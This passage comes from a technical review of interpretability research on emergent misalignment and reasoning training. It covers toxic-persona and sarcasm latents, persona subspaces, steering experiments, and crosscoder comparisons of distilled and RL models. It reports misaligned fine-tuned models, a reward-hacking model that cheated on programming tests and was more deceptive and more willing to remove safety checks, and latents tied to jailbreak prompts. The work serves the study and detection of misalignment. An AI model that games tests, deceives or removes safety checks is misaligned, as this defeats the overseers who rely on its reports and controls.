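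They averaged this increase over nine models that had learned obviously wrong answers, ranked the latents by that average, and kept the top 1,000, about one in 2,100 of them.

A latent's activation can rise without affecting behaviour, so they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents. They added the latent's direction at every token, first at a fixed strength and then, for the most promising latents, at a strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They kept the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly. The table describes six of them, and each number is the latent's rank by increase in activation.

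| Latent | Text on which it is active |
|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | Quotations from morally questionable characters |
| #89, sarcastic advice | Long passages of deliberately bad advice |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic remarks in reported speech |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |
| #340, "what not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
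| #249, understatement | Fiction that plays down something important |

The other four concern conflict in fiction, miscellaneous narration, scathing reviews and first-person stories. None of the nine latents that rose more than the toxic persona latent made the final list, so a large rise is a poor predictor of a latent's influence on behaviour.

The toxic-persona latent had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that ask the model to play a character. In chats, the three main sarcasm latents are most active on instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant. Their directions are more similar to one another than those of random latents,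 but they aren't duplicates.

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in much the same way as the persona selection theory. A sarcastic or malicious character is more likely to give bad advice than a helpful one, so fine-tuning can fit the bad examples by making such a character more active. This also brings out the character's other habits, so the model becomes misaligned on subjects absent from the training data. Some reasoning models trained with RL to give bad advice named such characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy persona" and "AntiGPT".

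Each misaligned model probably combines several personas, because none had the same pattern of bad behaviour as steering with any single latent produced. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic-persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make its factual answers less accurate, whereas steering with the sarcasm-and-satire latent did reduce accuracy. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had higher activity in the sarcasm-in-fiction latent and gave more absurd answers. In models trained on subtly wrong advice, the understatement latent tended to be active instead.

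### Latents that rise before behaviour changes

The rise in the toxic-persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in Wang and colleagues' main comparison. The researchers could tell them apart with a single prompt when they used the most relevant latents. This separation is less surprising because they had ranked the latents by how much they rose in some of the same models.

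In the experiments with mixed training data, the number of examples stayed at 6,000 while the share of bad ones varied. Misalignment first became measurable when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic-persona latent was already clearly more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

The toxic-persona latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned reward hacking, which here meant cheating on programming tasks by changing, skipping or hard-coding the tests. This model scored 0% on the 44 misalignment prompts, but the latent was more active on them than in a comparison model that had learned not to cheat. The increase was smaller than in the broadly misaligned models. In other tests, the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks, so the latent probably reflected a real change. Wang and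 colleagues therefore suggest using such latents to monitor training.

These results suggest that fine-tuning gradually strengthens an existing direction, but a new one could also grow gradually. The misalignment is also easy to reverse. Training a model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code for 35 steps on secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This could mean that the original fine-tuning had only switched between existing characters, or that it had added a small new component that was easy to suppress.

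### What a pre-training dictionary can't show

Wang and colleagues' dictionary came from pre-training, so each of its latents estimated something the base model represented. Any new direction created by fine-tuning would have ended up in the reconstruction error or in the nearest old latents, as in the earlier toy example. The method is designed to find old features in new use, and it could not have revealed a new feature.

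Wang and colleagues used an ordinary SAE because they expected the important representations to form during pre-training and thought a brief fine-tuning run would leave the model similar enough for the SAE to work. For longer fine-tuning, they suggest tools such as crosscoders.

Fine-tuning may have created a new feature even if steering with an old latent suppresses the behaviour. Suppose the toy model has a *villain* feature with direction $(1,0,0)$, and bad-advice training changes the activation on an ordinary question from $(0,1,0)$ to $(2,1,2)$. In the base dictionary, the villain latent rises from 0 to 2, and the new third component is left in the reconstruction error. If the model's tendency to give a harmful answer depends on the sum of the first and third components, that sum is now 4. Ablating villain reduces it to 2, so half the tendency remains. But steering can subtract more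 villain than the activation contains. Subtracting 4 gives $(-2,1,2)$, which reduces the sum to zero even though half of it came from the new direction.

Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that kept incoherence at or below 10%, so their result could include this kind of overcompensation. The positive steering result is easier to interpret. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, so the later layers could already turn this direction into bad behaviour before the bad-advice training.

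### Features that become less active

Bad-advice training also makes some latents less active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same dictionary to describe the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most. Many of those that could re-align the misaligned models concern answers to questions, explanations or practical advice. Adding one of the re-aligning latents brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, whereas each of the others increased incoherence.

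On web pages, this latent is active on instructional and explanatory text. In chats, it is most active on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's message, where it is also the most active latent in the dictionary. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

This is relevant to the latents on template tokens in Gemma, which looked like the best candidates for new directions. GPT-4o seems to use an old representation of explanatory writing at a marker that ordinary text would rarely contain. The base dictionary can only describe the marker using old latents, though, so the chat model's direction could have rotated away from the old one. Still, an old direction can evidently account for much of what happens at a template token.

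The rising and falling latents also differ in their effects. Subtracting the falling latents from the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misaligned. Adding the toxic-persona latent did make it misaligned, and subtracting that latent from misaligned models made them less so. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic persona as a driver of misalignment and the assistant features as protective. If that is right, re-aligning a model with an assistant feature doesn't show that losing the feature caused the misalignment, since steering a model strongly towards ordinary helpful answers might counteract many different causes.

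### A subspace from before the harmful training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) addressed the timing more directly by extracting the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, first generated an answer under a neutral instruction. It then processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations should reflect who seemed to be speaking.

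Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and kept the four main directions of difference in each, which together define a subspace. The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces in the model's 5,120 dimensions. About 82% of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace for style, so the subspaces weren't simply capturing a way of writing.

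To remove the shared subspace during fine-tuning, Nadaf projected it out of the activations whenever the model processed text. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation is

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} - UU^{\top}\mathbf{x},$$

which is the ablation formula for several directions at once. A separate experiment added the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning.

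| Experiment | Coherent, misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Same, with a random subspace removed during training | 27.5% |
| Same, with the persona subspace removed during training | 0.0% |
| Original model, persona subspace added at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. Since Nadaf had fixed the persona subspace beforehand, this is better evidence for reuse than finding a pre-existing latent in a model that is already misaligned. The chat model could represent a reckless speaker and turn that representation into misaligned answers before it was trained on any harmful data.

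Projecting the same subspace out of the weight updates, so that training could not write along it directly, had almost no effect (26.6% compared with 26.7%). This result is consistent with re-triggering, because training can change what activates a direction without writing along it, as it did with GPT-2's toxic vectors.

However, the removal experiment has a serious weakness, because removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had required it to stay within 5 points. A model that hasn't learned the narrow task can hardly generalise from it. Nadaf measured the narrow task and the broad misalignment on the same alignment scale, so we should partly expect the two to fall together. But the experiment can't show whether the removal took away a specifically misaligned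 structure or the model's ability to represent any bad character.

The random control also has a weakness, because removing a random subspace may disturb the activation less than removing the persona subspace. A random subspace with a few dimensions out of 5,120 normally contains well under 1% of an activation's squared length, while the persona subspace may contain much more. Nadaf matched the number of dimensions but did not run a control that matched the share of squared length.

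Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, with a confidence interval from 17% to 52%, which is harder to reconcile with complete reuse. The remaining misalignment could depend on other old features or on directions that fine-tuning added, or removing the subspace after training may be a weaker intervention. Nadaf's measurement can't distinguish between these possibilities.

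Attempts to block known directions during training also give mixed results. Nadaf cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that penalizing activity along a trait's direction failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. In work by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), misalignment returned during the second pass through the data despite a penalty on the relevant latents. Fine-tuning can evidently produce these traits through other representations when the usual ones are penalized, but nobody has shown whether those representations are new.

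All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model with 14 billion parameters. The model had already been fine-tuned for chat, so that earlier fine-tuning, rather than pre-training, could have created or sharpened the subspace. The subspace has an average cosine similarity of 0.565 with the model's assistant axis, which makes this more plausible. Removing only the part of the subspace perpendicular to that axis still prevented all misalignment, so the overlap doesn't explain the main result, though it leaves open where the subspace came from.

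### Why different fine-tunes converge

Separate fine-tunes of Llama had compatible refusal directions, which suggested that the directions produced by fine-tuning aren't arbitrary. Misalignment directions can be compared across fine-tunes in the same way. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{5120}$, or about 0.014.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) found much more agreement across models. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues subtracted one misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. Besides this general direction, they found separate ones for particular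 kinds of misalignment.

Nadaf compared how activations shifted in three published models, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on advice about extreme sports. After Nadaf removed the part of the change common to all three, their activations still shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. Comparable random weight changes gave a similarity of 0.11.

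This agreement shows that the direction is not arbitrary, but it could still be new. As with refusal, the later layers of the shared starting model may respond more readily to some directions than to others. Training could then push all three models along the most effective direction, even if the starting model had never used it.

The model's representations before harmful fine-tuning seem to affect where misalignment appears afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded activations on the evaluation questions before this fine-tuning. Activations from both the pre-trained model and its instruction-tuned version could predict detailed alignment scores after it. This fits the reuse view, but a new direction could also have uneven effects that depend on how the original model represented each question.

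### Looking for the features in pre-training

The most direct evidence about base models comes from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), a study of 17 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, of the open model OLMo-3 7B. To find a direction for "evil", the researchers had the model continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who was harmful in one version and harmless in the other. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of continuation. They used the same method for sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), rudeness and humour.

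Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may have existed earlier, but the model couldn't yet write the coherent text needed to find them. Early directions for evil could steer the final chat model, which had gone through SFT, preference training and RL. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model inherits these directions from pre-training.

Directions can transfer without being nearly the same, though. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pre-training (about 73 degrees apart), and they still worked, although later directions worked better. Steering therefore shows that an early direction overlaps with something the chat model uses, but the chat model may mainly use a direction that has rotated far from the early one.

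The results also varied between models. In Apertus-8B, another open model, evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the chat version, but later ones worked better. The researchers showed that both models had a direction for evil characters before fine-tuning. They didn't train either model on bad advice, so they didn't show that emergent misalignment uses that direction.

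The base model's pre-training data also seems to matter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned version. The researchers varied how much of the misaligned version appeared in pre-training, then trained the models to be aligned before making them misaligned on a narrow task. For an easy task, the pre-training mixture had little effect on how far the misalignment spread. For a hard one, the spread relative to the change on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as pre-training included more misaligned examples. The researchers suggest that the model needs this early exposure to build representations that fine-tuning can later use. The evidence is tentative because it covers only one easy and one hard task, but few other experiments change pre-training.

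In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) worked backward from misaligned models to web pages. They fine-tuned four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on harmful advice, and trained matching versions on good advice about the same subjects. They compared these versions with each other, rather than with the original model, to exclude changes that come from the subject alone. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active in the models trained on harmful advice, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity were less active.

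Of 126 latents selected by their descriptions, 25 caused coherent misalignment when added to an aligned model. Adding one Gemma 3 27B latent, which is active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for harmful fine-tuning. Random latents from the same high-ranking groups almost never had such an effect. As in GPT-4o, how much a latent's activation rose did not predict how well it steered the model.

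To see what these latents might have represented during pre-training, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the latents. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and cynical political commentary. Because the models' pre-training data isn't public, this ranking can't show which documents the models originally learned the latents from.

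The researchers then fine-tuned models on documents like these. Cleaned-up human texts, paired with suitable questions, didn't produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. When the models were instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that a language model wrote using the same documents as inspiration, the rate reached 10.8%, with 5% of answers incoherent. Synthetic examples based on random documents generally had a weaker effect.

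Villainous content alone was evidently not enough to make the assistant misaligned. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant role, and that question-and-answer examples do this much more efficiently than stories. This would be re-triggering, since fine-tuning would create a new connection between old features. However, their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the style of model-written text. They also acknowledge that their method, which uses existing dictionaries, only identifies changes in existing features, and that crosscoders might reveal new ones.

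### The persona-collapse account

All these explanations assume that the model's characters remain intact and that training changes which one it uses. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to play 100 ordinary characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5. Each character rated each statement ten times.

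The original GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after the same amount of training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. Across four models, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of this instability came from fine-tuning in general.

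Costa and Vicente also looked inside Qwen3-235B while it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions the differences between characters occupied, using the participation ratio

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th main direction. If four directions have equal variance, the ratio is 4. If one has three quarters of the variance and the other three share the rest equally, it is about 1.7. Adding the same villain direction to every character would leave the ratio unchanged, because it wouldn't affect the differences between them.

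Insecure-code training lowered the final-layer ratio by 10.5% relative to the original model, while secure-code training lowered it by only about 3.5%. The gap between the two was largest in the last layers and averaged just half a percentage point across all 94 layers. Turning up the toxic persona for every character can't explain this result, so something else must have changed too.

The evidence for a real collapse is still modest. There was only one training run for each kind of data. On a 100-point scale, the coherence of the model's answers to open questions fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after training on insecure code and to 45.6 after training on secure code. Some of the questionnaire results could also come from a change of character, since a sarcastic or malicious speaker might give extreme and inconsistent ratings on purpose. However, Costa and Vicente found that asking the original models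 to play toxic characters lowered their scores for care and fairness, whereas these scores mostly stayed high in the misaligned models.

Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful fine-tuning may make the model's representations of "assistant", "helpful" and misaligned behaviour less distinct, by turning their existing directions towards each other. If so, fine-tuning reshapes old features but does not necessarily create new ones. A dictionary from before the fine-tuning could easily miss this and show only that a toxic latent had become more active. Costa and Vicente point out that the directions could shift and the latent could become more active at the same time.

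### Created, reshaped or re-triggered

The toxic-persona and sarcasm features very probably existed before fine-tuning. They correspond to recognisable characters in ordinary text, and adding them to the original chat models already produces bad behaviour. Harmful fine-tuning makes them active on ordinary questions, so "re-triggered" is the best description. Fine-tuning may also have strengthened them or changed their direction somewhat. It is uncertain whether they account for all of the misalignment, since removing Nadaf's subspace after training left almost two thirds of it.

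An experiment on a base model could settle much of this. Nadaf thinks the most valuable measurement still to make is extracting the persona subspace from a base checkpoint, and OLMo-3 would suit this because its intermediate checkpoints are public. Researchers could find the subspace using descriptions of reckless and careful characters, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did for evil, and fix it before any fine-tuning. They would then train both the base model and its chat version on bad advice, with good advice as a control.

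In each misaligned model, they could find the overall misalignment direction $\mathbf{m}$ with Soligo and colleagues' method and split it into two parts,

$$\mathbf{m} = UU^{\top}\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{r},$$

where $U$ spans the persona subspace from the base model and $\mathbf{r}$ is whatever lies outside it. Ablating each part separately would show how much of the misalignment depends on it. For a fair comparison, the random controls should contain as large a share of the activations as the parts they replace. The researchers should also check that the model can still play other characters and learn harmless narrow tasks.

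If ablating the first part removed nearly all the misalignment and ablating $\mathbf{r}$ did little, the features would be old ones that fine-tuning re-triggered. If $\mathbf{r}$ mattered, a broad search of the base model's activations, like the one proposed for chat-only latents, would help show whether $\mathbf{r}$ was another old feature that the persona subspace missed or a direction that fine-tuning created.

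## Features found after reasoning training

Bad-advice training is short and mostly changes a model's character. Reasoning training usually lasts much longer and improves skills that the base model shows only weakly, so it seems more likely to create new features. Researchers have found latents for self-correction, checking and doubt in models that reason at length. But developers make these models in two quite different ways, and the evidence for new features is stronger for one of them.

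### Imitation and trial and error

In distillation, a developer collects the written reasoning of a strong model and trains another model to imitate it. This is SFT on long transcripts. DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen and Llama on transcripts from its reasoning model R1, and much of the research on reasoning features uses these distilled models. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts instead.

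A common form of RL is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and training makes the answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, their advantage is about 1.7, and that of the six wrong ones is about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore has to start from things the model already does now and then, although strengthening one behaviour can bring others within reach.

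Distillation has no such limit. The loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the student model gives to the teacher's token, so the loss is largest where the teacher writes tokens the student was unlikely to write. We should therefore expect distillation to create more new features than RL does.

### Reflection and doubt in distilled models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on three distilled Qwen models and their base models, using 400 million tokens split evenly between R1's reasoning and general text. Most latents were shared between the base and distilled models. Among the 100 latents most specific to the distilled model, some were active when the model doubted its reasoning, often around the word "Wait", and others when it checked a result. On average, latents were weighted more towards the distilled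 model in the 14-billion-parameter pair than in the smaller pairs.

The 100 latents most specific to the base model were sometimes active on reasoning too. Baek and Tegmark think these merely detect the word "wait", partly because steering the base model with them didn't make it correct itself more often. They may be right, but adding the *distilled* model's self-reflection direction to the base model would be a better test of novelty.

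They also ablated latents that were often active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "However". The distilled model's scores for those words dropped clearly, while the base model's hardly changed. Some of this contrast follows from how they selected the latents, which all had a longer direction in the distilled model. If a latent's direction is four times as long there, zeroing the latent removes four times as much from the distilled model as from the base model.

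Steering a distilled model by adding one latent's direction made it reason at great length about "What is 5-1?" and check its answer several times. Steering with a latent linked to drawing conclusions made it continue the sequence 16, 32, 48 after a short calculation, without its usual detours.

Distillation also seems to rearrange older features. Baek and Tegmark tested whether pairs of words with the same relation, such as man and woman or king and queen, differ by similar vectors. At 14 billion parameters, these differences were more consistent in the distilled model than in its base model for every relation they tested, but in the smallest pair of models, they were usually more consistent in the base model.

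Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked at what happens just before a distilled Llama 8B model writes "wait". If $M$ is the probability of that word, a latent's contribution is the amount by which $M$ falls when the latent is set to zero. Measuring this separately for 32,768 latents would be expensive, so they used the approximation

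$$m_j \approx f_j\,(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} M),$$

where the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} M$ gives the effect on $M$ of a small change in each part of the activation. They then examined the 50 latents that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it.

Troitskii and colleagues classified the latents by norm in an L1 crosscoder. Many latents in both the promoting and suppressing groups were shared with the base model. No promoting latents were exclusive to the base model, and more suppressing than promoting latents were exclusive to the distilled model. The researchers warn readers to treat these categories with caution.

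The promoting latents mostly seemed tied to the word "wait" itself. Adding one often made the model write "wait" over and over, and subtracting it made the word disappear. The suppressing latents had more varied effects when the model worked on a problem about three primes that add up to 100. Depending on the latent, the model returned to its initial approach, wrote repeatedly that it didn't know, or began writing about something it had supposedly read in the news.

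The researchers then steered with each of four latents separately during the first 100 tokens of answers to 100 maths problems. The median answer became 21–45% longer. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 84% for three latents, close to the 81% without steering, and fell to 61% for the fourth. The added vector was 1.5 times as long as the activation, so the usual caution about strong steering applies.

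Other work on distilled models has found similar behaviours without a crosscoder. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained an SAE on activations at the ends of reasoning steps, mainly in a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Latents for reflection and backtracking formed clusters. Removing an averaged reflection direction reduced self-checking, and adding it increased self-checking. In one example, neither change altered the final answer. Such a direction is useful for controlling the finished model, but its effect doesn't show when the model acquired it.

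### Reasoning or the words that go with it

A latent that is active whenever a model reconsiders its work may represent reconsideration or the word "Wait". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this on latents much more active on reasoning transcripts than on ordinary web text. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the top 100 latents and inserted a few of each latent's most activating words or phrases into text without reasoning.

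Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded. In the distilled Llama model that Troitskii and colleagues studied, 77% of the latents selected on maths transcripts responded, as did 59% of those selected on general questions. These totals include weak responses, and only 46% and 25% of the latents, respectively, showed a large effect.

Ma and colleagues then tested 248 latents that had not responded to inserted words. A language model guessed what each latent detected and tried to write counterexamples: texts without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. No latent passed this test. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

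Sparsity may explain why SAEs tend to find such cues. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue of strength 1 along one direction, and a reasoning component of the same total length spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, with strength 0.1 in each. As in complete shrinkage, a penalty $\lambda$ subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each strength and sets any strength below $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while all 100 parts of the reasoning component become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version of this effect for reasoning that varies randomly from one text to the next.

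Their standard is demanding, though. The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and it would help to know how many undisputed features would pass the same test. A latent might also respond to an inserted "wait" because the word signals that someone is about to reconsider. Only one of the six models in the study was a distilled reasoning model, and Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many latents. Still, activity around "Wait" is weak evidence for a reasoning feature, and even weaker evidence for a *new* one. A distilled model writes that word much more often than its base model, so a latent that merely predicts the word could look exclusive to the distilled model.

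A similar problem affects features found with RL rewards. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from RL and trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for them. Some latents separated the two groups cleanly, which looks like a way to find features of good reasoning.

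The answers also differed in much simpler ways. Among the high-reward answers, 99% put a final result in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The median high-reward answer had 1,211 words and the median low-reward answer 453. A classifier that saw only the text ranked a random high-reward answer above a random low-reward one about 83% of the time. A classifier that used only the answer's length, whether it had a boxed result and whether its reasoning section was properly closed did so 70% of the time, although this varied a lot between test splits. An SAE trained on ordinary text had no latents that separated the groups. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their latents mostly track whether an answer is complete. The study is small, with a single run of each experiment, but the same problem could affect any comparison between successful and failed answers.

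### The same problems learned by SFT and by RL

Most comparisons of distillation and RL use models from different developers, trained on different data. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, avoided much of this mismatch by training both kinds of model themselves. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B and used the same 47,000 maths problems for both methods. For distillation, they used SFT on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. For RL, they used GRPO with eight attempts per problem and a reward for the right final answer.

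Both methods greatly improved performance in maths. On a standard set of 500 problems, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 26% to 68% with SFT and to 77% with RL. Outside maths, the results depended on the method. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the same model's score fell from 79% to 52% after SFT but rose to 90% after RL.

Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder for each fine-tuned model and its base. For each latent, they divided the length of its direction in the fine-tuned model by the total length of its directions in both models. A score of 0.5 means the lengths are equal, and 1 means the latent is exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Most latents scored near 0.5 for both methods. But SFT produced many above 0.8 and some close to 1, as well as a noticeable number near 0, which would be features that the fine-tuned model had dropped. RL produced very few at either end. A crosscoder trained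 on all three models at once showed the same contrast, as did another experiment starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The count of exclusive latents may include features that already existed before fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues used an L1 penalty and classified latents by norm, which can make a shared concept look exclusive when it is only weaker in one model. At a share of 0.8, the base direction is still a quarter as long as the fine-tuned one. This flaw affects the results for both SFT and RL, so the contrast between them remains, but it may not reflect a difference in new features. If SFT strengthens many old features and RL strengthens few, an L1 crosscoder could give SFT more exclusive latents even if neither method created any new directions.

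The "identical data" were identical only in the problems, since the SFT models learned from a teacher model's text and the RL models from their own. The learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT, so some of the difference may come from larger changes to the weights. The crosscoder's training text may also have favoured SFT, because half of it was reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which probably resembles the teacher's long solutions more than the RL model's answers. Training another model to imitate the RL model's correct answers, at both learning rates, would show whether the text, the size of the update or the training method matters most.

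Shi and colleagues also trained a new crosscoder after each fifth of training and listed the 50 latents most exclusive to the fine-tuned model. The SFT lists overlapped heavily, while consecutive RL lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. They infer that SFT fixes its features early and that RL keeps reorganising them.

Random differences between crosscoders could explain the RL result more simply. If RL produces hardly any clearly exclusive latents, the top 50 are nearly tied, and small differences can reorder them. Shi and colleagues note that separately trained crosscoders may learn entirely different dictionaries, and give this as a reason for their three-model version. Repeating the analysis with several crosscoders for the *same* checkpoint would show how much the lists change without further training of the model.

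### Fifty features for transfer

Shi and colleagues next looked for features that let maths training help on other subjects. From each of five sets of multiple-choice questions, they selected those that the RL model answered correctly and the base model did not. For each set, they ranked latents by how much more active they were in the RL model at the last token of the selected questions. They kept only the latents that scored high on all five sets, which left 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

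Zeroing these latents in the RL model made some of its correct answers wrong, and fixing them at 3 in the base model made some of its wrong answers correct. The table gives the percentage of the selected questions whose answers changed. LogiQA and PIQA were not used to choose the latents. The last column gives the success rate of random guessing.

| Questions | Qwen3-4B: lost by zeroing | Qwen3-4B: gained by amplifying | Qwen2.5-7B: lost by zeroing | Qwen2.5-7B: gained by amplifying | Random guessing |
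|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2 | 36.3 | 21.9 | 12.5 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9 | 36.0 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 20 |
| HeadQA | 21.2 | 21.2 | 23.8 | 14.3 | 20–25 |
| SciQ | 14.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 | 55.6 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 40.0 | about 25 |
| LogiQA (new) | 24.5 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 25 |
| PIQA (new) | 17.6 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 32.9 | 50 |

If these results hold up, they suggest that reasoning training reuses what the base model already has. The base model's later layers could already turn the latents into better answers, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the model has the relevant circuitry but does not normally activate it.

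The test's design makes it hard to know whether they hold up. Amplification was tested only on questions the base model had failed, and ablation only on questions the RL model had answered correctly, so the base model's score could only rise and the RL model's could only fall. Any disturbance that made the base model choose at random would gain about 25% on four-option questions, and half of the fourteen gains in the table are no higher than guessing would produce. The larger gains are more interesting, but they may also reflect how the questions were selected. Since the RL model got the amplification questions right, the correct option may often have been the base model's close second choice, and a slight push in many directions could make it the first choice.

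Shi and colleagues report no control with random features. To show that these particular latents are responsible for transfer, they would need to amplify and ablate random sets of 50 or 16 latents with similar activity and direction lengths, and score all the questions, including those the base model already answered correctly.

There may also have been less transfer than the selected questions suggest. Qwen2.5-7B's overall score on CommonsenseQA fell slightly after RL, from 77.6% to 76.1%. The method still found questions that only the RL model answered correctly, as it would for any two models that make different mistakes. Qwen3-4B's base model scored 20.1% on the same test, far below the 7B base model and almost exactly what guessing among five options would give. It probably had trouble with the answer format, so its rise to 50.5% after RL could partly reflect learning to give answers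 in the expected form.

This would also explain why the selected latents overlapped so much across subjects, by more than 80% in some cases. All the measurements came from the last token of a question, where the model is about to answer, so a latent for "answer now" would appear in every set. The usual versions of these tests compare the probabilities of the options without letting the model write out its reasoning, so reasoning skill is an even less obvious explanation.

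The ranking also has a technical weakness. A crosscoder's encoder adds contributions from both models, but Shi and colleagues computed each model's activity using only its own part of the encoder. Suppose a feature has strength 2 in both models, and the encoder weights are 1.5 for the RL model and 0.5 for the base model, with no offset. The separate activities are then 3 and 1, although the feature hasn't changed.

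### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for reuse in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They tried to reproduce a reasoning model's performance by applying a few steering directions to its base model. If base models can already check results, set subgoals and backtrack, then steering them to do so at the right times should recover much of the performance that reasoning training added.

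They first sorted the reasoning model's sentences into types by averaging the activations within each sentence and training a very small SAE on the averages. The SAE usually had 5 to 15 latents, so each had to cover a broad type of reasoning step. The small size made the result unusually stable. In five runs with different random seeds on one model, 93% of the latents matched, compared with about 30% for some much larger SAEs.

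They then trained a steering direction in the base model for each type of step. They ran both models on the reasoning model's text and found the tokens where the two predicted different next words. At each of these tokens, they used the SAE to identify the type of step and trained that type's direction so that the base model would predict the reasoning model's word. They also trained a small network to set the steering strength.

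In the resulting hybrid, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If their predictions match, the hybrid uses that token. If they differ, the SAE selects a type of step based on the reasoning model's activation, and the corresponding direction steers the base model as it generates the next token.

To measure success, Venhoff and colleagues calculated how much of the accuracy gap the hybrid closed,

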